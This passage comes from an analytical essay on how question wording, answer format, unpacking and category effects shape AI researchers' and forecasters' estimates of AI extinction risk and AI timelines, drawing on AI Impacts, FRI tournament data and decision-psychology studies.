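| Control minus general | 4 points | 2.4 | 3.2 points | 1.2 |
| General minus 100-year | 6 points | 2.4 | 1.8 points | 1.2 |
| Control minus 100-year | 10 points | 2.7 | 5.0 points | 1.4 |

The difference in shares is only 1.7 standard errors, which is too small to establish whether the control question raised the answers. The difference in means is stronger evidence, at about 2.7 standard errors, and the means also reflect changes among people who answered well above 10%. But the 2.7 figure depends on the assumed spread of answers. If every respondent had answered either 0% or 100%, the widest possible spread, the difference in means would also be only 1.7 standard errors.

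The 2022 survey adds a little support. Its groups had 149 and 162 people, so the shares would have had to differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance. The doubled median could also have been due to chance. But the difference was in the same direction in both years, so the wording probably does affect AI researchers' answers.

The 100-year version should get lower answers because it adds a time limit. In 2023 the mean was 14.4% with the limit and 16.2% without it. Taken at face value, these means imply that researchers placed about 89% of the risk within the next century. The LessWrong reader found it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than 100 years away, but accepted that it was logically possible. This difference shows no sign of an artifact. The largest difference in the table, between the control version and the 100-year version, is not a clean test of wording,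 because the two questions differ in both the cause and the time limit, and either event could happen without the other.

The likely wording effect is also small compared with the disagreement among researchers. The mean answer was about a fifth higher for the control question than for the general question. In the latest survey, a researcher at the 75th percentile gave a probability 25 times as high as one at the 25th. Hanania concludes from this spread that the field cannot agree on anything.

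But the wording effect is comparable to the year-to-year changes that make the news. In the fourteen months between the 2023 survey and the December 2024 survey, the median on the general question doubled, but the mean rose by only 2.1 points. Replacing "AI advances" with "human inability to control" AI made a difference of more than 2.1 points within a single survey.

The result is similar when the three direct versions are combined. About 47% of all respondents answered 10% or more in 2023, compared with 51% in December 2024. That increase is about 2.8 standard errors, so it probably wasn't due to chance alone. But concern rose only modestly, and the median doubled mainly because the share answering 10% or more passed 50%.

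We can't tell from the combined figures whether the control question again produced the higher answers in 2024. The overall mean of 18.2% almost matches the general question's 18.3%. That could result from a high mean on the control question and a low one on the 100-year question, or from nearly identical means on all three questions.

Not every change of wording affects AI researchers' answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,329 respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, which it defined using examples. Half the respondents saw four examples, and the other half saw a fifth, about bias in AI. The two groups' answers did not differ noticeably (p = 0.564, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time). With about 660 people in each group, the test would probably have detected a shift of six or seven percentage points in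 the share who wanted more safety research.

This is some evidence that researchers don't react to every detail of a question. It is weaker evidence about their answers on extinction, because respondents chose from five options ranging from "much less" to "much more" instead of giving a number. Adding a fifth example to a list of four is also a small change.

### Why these tests leave the format untouched

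All three direct questions asked for a percentage. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that researchers could type in any number. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million could have entered 0.0001. But AI Impacts gave no example of a risk that small and did not ask anyone to answer in odds.

The experiment therefore can't detect a distortion that affects every version equally. If researchers' real beliefs averaged 0.16% for the general question and 0.19% for the control question, and the percentage format multiplied every answer by 100, the survey would show 16% and 19%, almost exactly what AI Impacts found.

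*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that an effect like the one FRI found in the public might also apply to its own respondents, although their knowledge of AI and quantitative training may protect them somewhat.

Researchers may appear more worried about AI when they have to give a probability. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics, the study of how computers process language, whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They didn't ask for numbers, and only 36% agreed. Yet in the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, most respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or a comparable loss of human power, which is worse than most people's idea of a nuclear war.

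The two surveys reached different researchers, and the linguists' question covered only decisions made by AI, which leaves out some kinds of misuse. Still, the contrast between their results fits the idea that some people write "5%" when they mean "I don't really expect this". It also fits a simpler explanation, that people call something plausible only if its probability is well above 5%. Asking the same researchers both questions would help to distinguish these explanations.

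Comparing separate surveys can easily mislead. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University adapted the general AI Impacts question for their audience. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the researchers of 2023. The format differed, because the audience chose from ranges instead of typing a number. But the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question in parentheses, the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and more than two years of AI progress had passed, so we can't tell how much of the gap, if any, came from the format.

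### The dispute over the survey's framing

When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, many news outlets reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American responded with an article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told the magazine that people want to know what AI researchers think about these things. In October 2025 she published AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. She argued that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the survey is, and acknowledged that AI Impacts had contributed to them by describing its methods too briefly, especially in 2022.

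Headlines caused part of the exaggeration by leaving out disempowerment, which the question covers along with extinction. A researcher who expects humans to survive for millions of years as powerless dependants of machines should include the full probability of that outcome in their answer, and AI Impacts' figures don't separate it from extinction. The estimate for extinction alone could therefore be much lower than 5%.

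The different wordings AI Impacts used help show whether it chose one that produces alarming answers. The headlines used 5%, the lower of the two medians from the direct questions. The value question also had a median of 5%, even though extinction appeared there only as an example of the worst of five outcomes, alongside the possibility of rapid human flourishing. If focusing on extinction had greatly inflated the typical answer, the value question should have had a clearly lower median, although a preference for round numbers could hide a moderate difference.

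The mean was 16.2% on the general question and 9% on the value question. The "one in six" average that some people cite therefore depends more on the question's wording than the 5% median does.

All four questions mention extinction, however, and researchers who aren't reminded of it rarely bring it up. Portfolio describes another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write whatever they liked. As Portfolio says, this is consistent with the AI Impacts results. A researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake videos, which are already here. But the 3% figure suggests that many AI Impacts respondents had to come up with a probability on the spot.

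Only 10.3% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. AI Impacts cites this as evidence that people with an ideological interest in the subject did not dominate the survey, and it does help to answer that complaint. But it also means that about nine in ten respondents were estimating something they had not thought about at length, so few of them are likely to have had a settled number to give.

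AI Impacts also registered its plans for the 2023 survey and its analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick the most striking result afterwards. But this could not stop the wording from affecting researchers' answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* warns that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question cause large changes in the answers, then even the combined answer of a large group is not an accurate guide to the truth. Its strongest examples from its own respondents come from forecasts of when AI will match human abilities, not from the extinction questions. Changing the form of the question in those forecasts moved the expected date by decades.

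## Format effects in the same researchers' forecasts of AI timelines

There are two ways to ask when something will happen. You can name a date and ask for a probability, as in "How likely are you to own a house within ten years?", or name a probability and ask for a date, as in "In how many years will there be an even chance that you own a house?" To be consistent, someone who answers "eight years" to the second question must answer at least 50% to the first.

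AI Impacts randomly assigns researchers to one of these two formats when it asks about AI timelines, but it has never done so for the extinction questions. The timeline questions are therefore the best available test of how much the answer format alone can change these researchers' estimates.

### A probability for a year, or a year for a probability

In the 2023 survey, half the respondents got the fixed-year format and gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half got the fixed-probability format and said how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Everyone kept the same format throughout the survey. For high-level machine intelligence, which can do every task, the longest fixed period was 40 years instead of 50 because AI Impacts kept a mistake from an earlier survey for consistency.

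AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers to show how the probability rises over time. It then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that this point was 34 years away for the fixed-year group and 17 for the fixed-probability group.

The two groups' combined forecasts also fall on opposite sides of 50% for the chance that machines will outperform humans at every task within 20 years. The fixed-probability group's forecast is above 50%, and the fixed-year group's is below it.

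Curve fitting probably explains little of this. The fixed-year group gave probabilities for 20 and 40 years, and the 34-year figure falls between the two, so AI Impacts did not have to extrapolate far beyond their answers.

Chance is not a good explanation either, because the fixed-year format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect in a 2019 survey, using forecasts from 289 authors. Respondents estimated when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The fixed-probability format made the expected wait 57% shorter. In an analysis that included the researchers' backgrounds and other features of the survey, the format was the only factor that significantly predicted the answers.

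The effect is large compared with the changes of opinion these surveys were designed to track. Between 2016 and 2019, the combined even-chance date moved by two years. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, AI Impacts' date moved by 13 years, which is less than the 17-year gap between the two formats. The format effect doesn't account for that change, because even the fixed-year group's estimate of 34 years in 2023 was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022.

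AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight. Its published date of 2047 therefore combines the answers of a group that said about 2040 and a group that said about 2057. The survey also used both formats for 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and building a payment website. As AI systems achieve these tasks, anyone with the data can check which format was more accurate.

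It is also unclear why the formats produce different forecasts. People may take the numbers in a question as a hint. A list of 10, 20 and 40 years suggests that 40 years is a long time, and a cautious person may hold back some probability even for the last date. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% suggests that such a year exists. Respondents could type "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years, but naming a year is easier.

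### All tasks and all occupations

The larger gap in the AI Impacts data comes from asking some respondents about all tasks and others about all occupations. The second group forecast when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each job better and more cheaply than humans.

| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
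| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task that a surgeon does, they can do a surgeon's job. The occupations date should therefore be no later than the tasks date, but it was more than sixty years later in all three surveys.

The wording also affects how much researchers seem to have changed their minds. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, while the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. The gap between the two dates is much smaller when researchers forecast a 10% chance of automation, which in 2023 they gave as 2027 for all tasks and 2037 for all occupations.

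The gap may not be entirely a framing effect, because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists several other differences between the questions. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". A researcher who fears a major war should therefore give a later date for occupations, and that would reflect a difference in the questions' meaning, not an artifact. But the fear would have to be strong to explain the whole gap. Suppose researchers put the chance of automating all tasks by 2116 at 80% if nothing disrupts science. To bring that down to 50%, they would need to see about a three-in-eight chance of a disruption that prevents it.

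The questions also differed in what preceded them. Before forecasting the automation of all occupations, respondents estimated when AI would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and many chose jobs in computing and mathematics, or in science. Thinking of the hardest job to automate may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs. If so, the gap is still an elicitation artifact, but the preceding questions caused it, and the word "occupations" may have contributed little.

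Respondents may also have understood the two questions differently. Some may have thought of tasks as mental work and of occupations as including physical work. Although the instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption", others may have thought about when society would let machines take over a job, which could be decades after machines are able to do it.

The gap is therefore hard to interpret for the same reason as the results of FRI's experiment with odds and example risks, which is that several things changed at once. AI Impacts could separate their effects by adding the sentence about undisrupted science to the occupations question, and by asking some people about all occupations without first mentioning particular jobs. Comparing fixed years with fixed probabilities isolates the effect of format much better, because both groups forecast the same event under the same assumptions.

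### Researchers and the public in one experiment

We can't tell from these surveys whether AI researchers are more or less susceptible to these effects than the public, because the public did not take them. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 US adults the same forecasting question in May 2024. The AI researchers had published in 2022 at the same six venues that AI Impacts used for its 2023 survey, so this was essentially the same population half a year later.

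The question was when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. Some respondents gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100. The rest gave the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

This time the format made no significant difference to the even-chance date. In the fixed-probability format, the median answer was 2050 in both groups, and the answers in the fixed-year format implied almost the same date. The result does not seem to depend on the method of summarising the answers. If we average the curves as AI Impacts does, the AI researchers' curve reaches 50% in about 2052 in the fixed-year format and about 2049 in the fixed-probability format, a gap of three years, compared with 17 on the question about all tasks.

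But the question format has a clear effect on either side of the even-chance date. Dreksler and colleagues also fitted a curve to each person's answers, so the formats can be compared at any date.

| Chance that AI has subjective experience | Fixed-year format: median (mean) | Fixed-probability format: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2034, AI researchers | 30% (36%) | 12% (26%) |
| By 2034, public | 30% (39%) | 15% (30%) |
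| By 2100, AI researchers | 71% (66%) | 90% (77%) |
| By 2100, public | 70% (64%) | 97% (78%) |

People who had to state probabilities gave answers closer to the middle of the scale, with higher chances for 2034 and lower chances for 2100 than the other group's answers implied. The two groups' curves cross around 2050, so their dates for a 50% chance look the same.

The format effect was about the same size in both groups. For 2034, the fixed-year format raised the mean by about 10 percentage points among AI researchers and 9 among the public. For 2100, it lowered the mean by about 11 points among researchers and 14 among the public. Dreksler and colleagues do not report a test of whether the effect differed between the groups. As a rough estimate, if answers in both formats varied about as much as the fixed-year answers did, the standard error of the difference between the groups' effects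 is nearly four points, so the observed differences of one and three points could easily be due to chance.

The question format shifted researchers' forecasts for 2034 by 10 points, more than three standard errors, so it affects researchers too. The survey is too small to rule out that they are moderately more or less susceptible than the public.

Part of the difference for 2100 arises because respondents couldn't answer "never" in the fixed-probability format. In a separate question, the median researcher put the chance that AI will never have subjective experience at 10%, and the median member of the public put it at 25%. Someone who sees a 25% chance of "never" can't consistently name a year when the probability reaches 90%, but this format required one. The public's greater doubt may be why its answers for 2100 shifted slightly more. The lack of a "never" option doesn't explain the results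 for 2034 so easily. It should have pushed people towards earlier dates, and so towards higher probabilities for 2034, but the fixed-probability group's probabilities were lower.

The format halved the expected wait for machines that can do every task, but it barely changed the date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of having subjective experience. The two surveys asked about different events and offered different dates, and nobody has tested which difference matters. A format effect measured on one question may therefore not apply to another, even when the respondents come from the same population.

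### When a share of votes became a probability

A question's format can also mislead people who read the results. In November 2025, FRI reported the LEAP result mentioned earlier as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid) as the best match for the state of AI.

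A pollster who expects a party to win 30% of the vote may think it has almost no chance of winning the election. Similarly, on the LEAP question, the share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" can differ from the probability of rapid progress, because the panel may be divided or wrong. Suppose an expert believes there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share is 20% of 90 plus 80% of 10, which is 26%. A colleague makes the same assumptions, except that he thinks the panel tends to overstate progress and expects 40% to choose "rapid" even if progress is slower. His best forecast is 50%, which is 24 points higher than hers, although both believe rapid progress is equally likely.

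The blogger titotal, following up another reader's complaint, found that FRI had described the question in three ways. The main text presented the figure as the probability of rapid progress. A footnote described it as the probability that panelists would choose "rapid". The question itself asked what percentage of panelists would choose it. FRI then corrected the report.

FRI asked indirectly partly so that it could reward accurate forecasts. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Karger also argued that a whole panel's judgement is more trustworthy than that of any one expert, who may be too stubborn to change his mind whatever happens. He pointed out that this was one question in a long report whose main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that last point, but thought FRI should also have asked the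 experts directly how likely each scenario was. The XPT had asked for both kinds of answer.

In the fixed-year format of the subjective-experience survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 25% for 2034. But when asked to guess the median answer among AI researchers, they typically said 50%.

Some LEAP respondents probably misread the question too. It was three and a half pages long, mostly scenarios, and did not repeat the instructions at the end. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. If he and the report's own writers could confuse a share with a probability, neither expertise nor forecasting skill reliably prevents this kind of mistake.

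But this episode doesn't show how much the question's format affected the answers, because FRI did not ask a random half of the panel for a direct probability. FRI corrected its description of the answers, but we still can't tell how many respondents misread the question, or whether their own probability of rapid progress was above or below 23%. The question would suit the framing tests that FRI has promised.

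Another critic objected that even the "slow" scenario included a lot of progress, such as robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and that this starting point might push forecasts up. An FRI researcher replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. So even with careful descriptions, experts can be forecasting different things when their answers look comparable.

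### From dates to extinction

AI researchers' timeline forecasts differed twofold depending on the question format, even though AI progress is the subject they know best. Their expertise and quantitative training, which AI Impacts suggests might protect them, did not prevent this. Few of them are likely to have views as settled about extinction, which is a reason to expect similar effects on their extinction estimates.

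Like the fixed-year format, the 100-year extinction question names a period and asks for a probability. AI Impacts has not reported a reversed version, such as "In how many years, if ever, will the chance that AI has caused human extinction reach 5%?" In the subjective-experience survey, asking for a probability drew answers towards the middle of the scale. If it has the same effect on extinction forecasts, where most researchers' answers are near the bottom, the usual format makes the risk look larger than a question about years would.

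There are good reasons to doubt that these format effects carry over to extinction estimates, though. On the question about all tasks, asking for probabilities had the opposite effect and lowered the estimated chance of the event within 20 years. Because the effect changes direction between questions, we can't use it to correct extinction estimates. Forecasting when something will happen also requires people to imagine how its probability grows over time, and the two formats make them do this in different ways. Estimating whether AI will ever cause extinction doesn't require that step. When AI Impacts varied the wording of the extinction question, the mean changed by only a few percentage points, although every version asked for a percentage.

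The sizes of the effects are also hard to compare. A twofold error would mean that a median of 5% should be 2.5% or 10%, which is far smaller than the 600,000-fold drop in the public's estimate of AI extinction risk. But the timeline tests could not have revealed a drop that large. The lowest probability in the fixed-probability format is 10%, so anything below it comes from the fitted curve and not from respondents' answers. For 2025, the curves for subjective experience give AI researchers a median of 4.6% in the fixed-year format and 0.12% in the fixed-probability format. Because the 0.12% is extrapolated from answers about much higher probabilities, this 38-fold difference is weak evidence of a format effect near zero.

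## Unpacking, answer categories and step-by-step estimates

A survey can ask about extinction as a single event or break it into parts. In the XPT, FRI asked for the total risk of extinction and for the separate risks from AI, nuclear war and other causes. AI Impacts asks researchers to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. Some writers multiply the probabilities of the steps that would have to happen before AI could destroy humanity. These methods can raise or lower people's estimates, depending on what gets broken up, even though the risk itself stays the same.

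### Support theory

The leading explanation comes from Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*. In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so one event can get two probabilities if it has two descriptions. Suppose that exactly one of two descriptions, A and B, is true. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, write the probability a person gives to A rather than B as

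P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for "support", the strength of the evidence the person has in mind for a description. The theory also assumes that support stays the same or rises when a list of parts replaces a general description. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" are the same event, but the longer description usually gets more support.

Suppose a woman is asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The evidence she can think of gives extinction a support of 1 and survival a support of 99, so she answers 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If the question mentions extinction "through loss of control, an engineered virus or a war between automated armies", and this list triples her support for extinction, her answer becomes 3/(3 + 99), or 2.9%. If the question instead lists ways to survive, such as engineers fixing the problem or governments stopping the research,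 and this triples her support for survival, she answers 1/(1 + 297), or 0.34%, so her answer is almost nine times higher with the first list than with the second.

This effect is proportionally largest for small probabilities. Tripling the support for an event nearly triples a 1% estimate but raises a 50% estimate only to 75%.

Unpacking an event into a list of possibilities may remind people of some they had overlooked, or it may draw their attention to ones they had already considered, so that they give those more weight.

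The theory doesn't predict that people exaggerate the probability of whatever they are judging. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) described a heart-attack patient to 149 medical students. Half estimated the chance that he would survive his hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%. Similarly, asking researchers for the chance that humanity survives AI should give roughly 100% minus their usual estimate for extinction, as long as the question doesn't list specific ways either outcome could happen.

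### Forecasters, physicians and political experts

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes the study of professionals that is most similar to extinction forecasting. It surveyed 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The second event requires the first, so it can't be more likely.

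| Respondents and outcome | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters: suspension of relations | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| Forecasters: 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |
| Students: flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |

The added cause was a dramatic rise in prices in the oil question and a Californian earthquake in the flood question. The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few high answers. Forecasters and students answered different questions, so the table doesn't show that professionals are more susceptible. But many of these forecasters had used scenarios in their work, and that experience did not protect them from the effect. They were also judging rare political events, on a scale with options down to "less than .01%", so the effect occurs at probabilities as low as the superforecasters'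 estimates of AI extinction. Even the larger ratio, 3.4, is well below the eightfold gap between the XPT's AI experts and its superforecasters.

Physicians make a related mistake with diagnoses. Redelmeier and his co-authors asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. On average, doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% from doctors with the short list.

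In another of their experiments, 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University considered the heart-attack patient. Each judged one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this stay in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

One of the four outcomes must happen, but the average estimates add up to 164%. Forgetfulness is a poor explanation here, since doctors don't need to be reminded that a patient may live for five years. The physicians also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to treat the question as a hint about which outcome was most likely. Koehler and colleagues note that researchers have found the same pattern among options traders.

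Unpacking may also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions. In Slovic and Monahan's experiment, a different answer scale changed clinicians' probabilities but not their willingness to force treatment on a patient. Redelmeier's respondents were students, not doctors, but the difference in results makes sense because a list changes what people are thinking about, while a new scale changes how they express a judgement.

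Philip Tetlock found a similar problem in political experts, described in his 2005 book on expert judgement. Some consultants try to cure overconfidence by having clients write detailed stories about how the future might unfold, and Tetlock tried this with his experts. Open-minded "foxes" were more easily carried away by the exercise than theory-driven "hedgehogs", because they could see how each of many stories might come true. Econlib (2006) presents this as an exception to the book's main finding that foxes predict better. In a class that Edge published, the speaker warned that scenarios can lead people to give too much probability to too many possibilities, and said that a total above one is a sign of incoherence.

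Tetlock's result suggests that openness to unfamiliar futures, which usually helps forecasters, can inflate their estimates when the questions come with vivid stories. This is a concern for superforecasters, whose reputation rests partly on open-mindedness. Tetlock and Lebow, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found the opposite weakness in hedgehogs, experts with strong theoretical commitments, who were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently.

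Both groups' median estimates in the XPT fell, though, over months of talking about AI catastrophe. Participants heard arguments against extinction as well as stories about it, and support theory doesn't predict a rise when both sides of a question are unpacked.

### Does "inability to control" supply a cause?

AI Impacts' control question, which drew somewhat higher answers than the general one, resembles the question about Poland because it adds a cause.

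According to Tversky and Kahneman, an added cause tends to raise the estimate if it explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind without prompting. In one of their problems, students ranked by likelihood what the police might find when investigating a smuggler. One group ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" higher than another group ranked the same killing with no motive given.

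Loss of control explains extinction well, and many AI researchers consider it fairly likely. The last condition is more doubtful. Researchers who have followed the debate will think of loss of control as soon as a survey mentions extinction, so naming it should add little to their estimates, but it may add a lot to the estimate of someone who works on image compression and has never followed the debate.

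If unpacking caused the difference, the control wording should have raised answers mainly among people who had thought little about AI risk. A difference of the same size among people who had thought about the subject at length would point to a misreading of the question. Anyone could check this in AI Impacts' published data.

The wording raised the researchers' ordinary mean by about a fifth and the forecasters' geometric mean threefold, but these figures aren't directly comparable. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% in a sceptical researcher's answer counts as a tripling in a geometric mean but hardly changes an ordinary mean. The AI Impacts means could therefore hide a large relative effect among the least worried researchers.

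Asking the same researchers both questions would help, but it might not remove the inconsistency. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The students saw both options together, and 58% chose the second, even though every man who fits the second description also fits the first. They seem to have missed this because age helps to explain a heart attack.

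News about AI may also raise several estimates at once. Koehler and colleagues asked 115 students and staff at Stanford to judge separately how likely a social science student was to be majoring in each of four subjects. Only seven gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher when the student had taken a course that suited all four majors, such as statistics, than when the course suited none. Similarly, a year of rapid AI progress could make abundance, mass unemployment and catastrophe all easier to imagine, and people asked about each separately could then raise all three estimates. AI Impacts' value question prevents this by making the answers sum to 100%, but it may introduce another distortion.

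### Five outcomes and a pull towards 20%

People who know little about a subject often spread probability evenly over the answers on offer, a tendency called partition dependence. Fox and Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that slight changes of wording can trigger it. People asked for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week tend to think of two possibilities, that it will or that it won't. If they are instead asked for the probability that the hottest day next week will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven, one for each day.

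Ding and Feldman's *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* reports that 49% of the original participants gave an equal-shares answer when the wording suggested many possibilities, compared with 19% when it suggested two. The effect persisted when participants had some evidence to use. After reading part of a job candidate's recommendation letter, they gave the candidate a median 40% chance of success with the two-possibility wording and 23% with the many-possibility wording. When Ding and Feldman repeated most of the studies with 603 Americans, they found a weaker effect in most of the judgement tasks and no consistent support for it in a task where people chose between bets.

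Those participants were lay people, but Fox and Clemen (2005) found the same tendency in experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities. They also found that it weakens as people learn more about the subject. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, similarly found that people with more relevant experience were less affected when they spread their choices over a menu. AI researchers have a great deal of experience with AI but none with human extinction, so it's unclear how much their experience would reduce the effect.

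On AI Impacts' value question, a researcher with no idea at all might give each of the five outcomes 20%. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models judgements like these as a mixture of the evidence and an equal share for each category. If w is the weight on the equal share, then

answer = w × 20% + (1 − w) × belief

The typical answer for "extremely bad" was 5%, which rules out a strong pull on the typical respondent. A researcher who considered the outcome impossible would still answer 5% if the weight were one quarter, so the weight can't be more than one quarter for anyone who answered 5%. In the 2019 survey that used the same categories, the median was 2%, so the typical weight was at most a tenth.

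A weaker pull toward an even split could still distort answers. If the even split had a weight of one fifth, a researcher who believed 1.25% would answer 5%, four times as much. The 5% median therefore shows that most respondents didn't divide their probability evenly, but it doesn't rule out that the categories affected their answers.

The categories may help explain why the mean on this question was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the general question about extinction or disempowerment. The general question suggests two possibilities, so an equal share is 50% instead of 20%. Suppose 24% of researchers had no real opinion and gave the equal share each time, while the rest averaged 5.5% on both questions. The means would then be 9% and 16.2%, as observed.

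But 24% is almost certainly too many. In the December 2024 survey, only 26% of respondents gave an answer of 25% or more to the direct questions, and they can't nearly all have meant "I don't know". Partition dependence probably explains some of the gap between the means, and differences in meaning or other effects explain the rest.

Respondents spread their probability widely. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68.3% considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least 5% to "extremely bad". Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to "extremely good". These answers could reflect reasonable uncertainty about the long-run future or a reluctance to leave any category at zero.

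AI Impacts could test for partition dependence by offering a random half of its respondents only three outcomes, with "extremely bad" described the same way. If that half gave "extremely bad" a higher probability than the other half did, the number of categories would be the cause. No one seems to have run this test on AI researchers or superforecasters. The same problem could affect LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, where an equal split would give each scenario 33%. The experts' 23% for "rapid" might have been lower if FRI had split slower progress into several scenarios.

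### Do the tournament's numbers add up?

If spelling out causes inflates estimates, the risks people give for separate causes should sum to more than the risk they give for extinction as a whole. In the XPT, the superforecasters' medians for separate causes sum to less than their median for extinction as a whole. The first column of the table gives these medians for extinction by 2100. The other two columns give pooled forecasts from superforecasters and experts, converted to a risk per year.

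| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters, median by 2100 | All participants, median per year | All participants, mean per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 0.0129% | 0.120% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.0013% | 0.021% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | – | – |
| Causes outside human control | 0.0043% | 0.0001% | 0.008% |
| Sum of the causes | 0.47% | 0.014% | 0.149% |
| Any cause, asked directly | 1% | 0.029% | 0.165% |

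The superforecasters' medians for the separate causes of extinction add up to less than half of their median for the total. Medians don't have to add up, even when every forecaster is consistent, so this gap doesn't show that superforecasters are immune to unpacking or that they underrate specific causes. Suppose three forecasters each put total extinction risk at 3%, and one attributes it all to AI, one to nuclear war and one to pathogens. The median for the total is 3%, but the median for each cause is zero.

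Medians would add up exactly if participants' estimates ranked in the same order on every question, with the same person in the middle each time. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological risks. So the medians should come closer to adding up than in the invented example, but the match is far from perfect.

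The missing half percentage point may also include risk from causes that FRI did not ask about, including combinations such as a war followed by a pandemic. The pathogen figure isn't fully comparable with the other medians, because FRI left that question out of the main tournament and the people who answered it elsewhere were not exactly the same group. FRI left it out because its funders worried that discussing how to kill everyone with a virus could spread dangerous information.

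Means are a better check than medians because they do add up. In the pooled forecasts, the medians for separate causes again sum to about half of the total, but the means sum to about nine-tenths of it. The remaining tenth has to cover pathogens and everything unlisted, which is not implausible. At least part of the superforecasters' apparent shortfall therefore probably arises because medians don't add up.

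The means leave out forecasts of exactly zero, and the conversion to yearly risks slightly understates the risk from each separate cause for people who expect extinction. A few very worried participants also dominate the means. One gave a forecast equivalent to a 96% chance of extinction by 2100, which accounts for about a sixth of the mean for the total. The figures therefore show mainly that the most worried participants were roughly consistent, and they don't separate experts from superforecasters.

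The domain experts' medians can't settle the question either. Their median estimates of extinction risk were 3% from AI, 0.55% from nuclear war and 6% from any cause. But AI specialists gave the first estimate and nuclear specialists the second, so the sum of those two doesn't describe anyone's beliefs.

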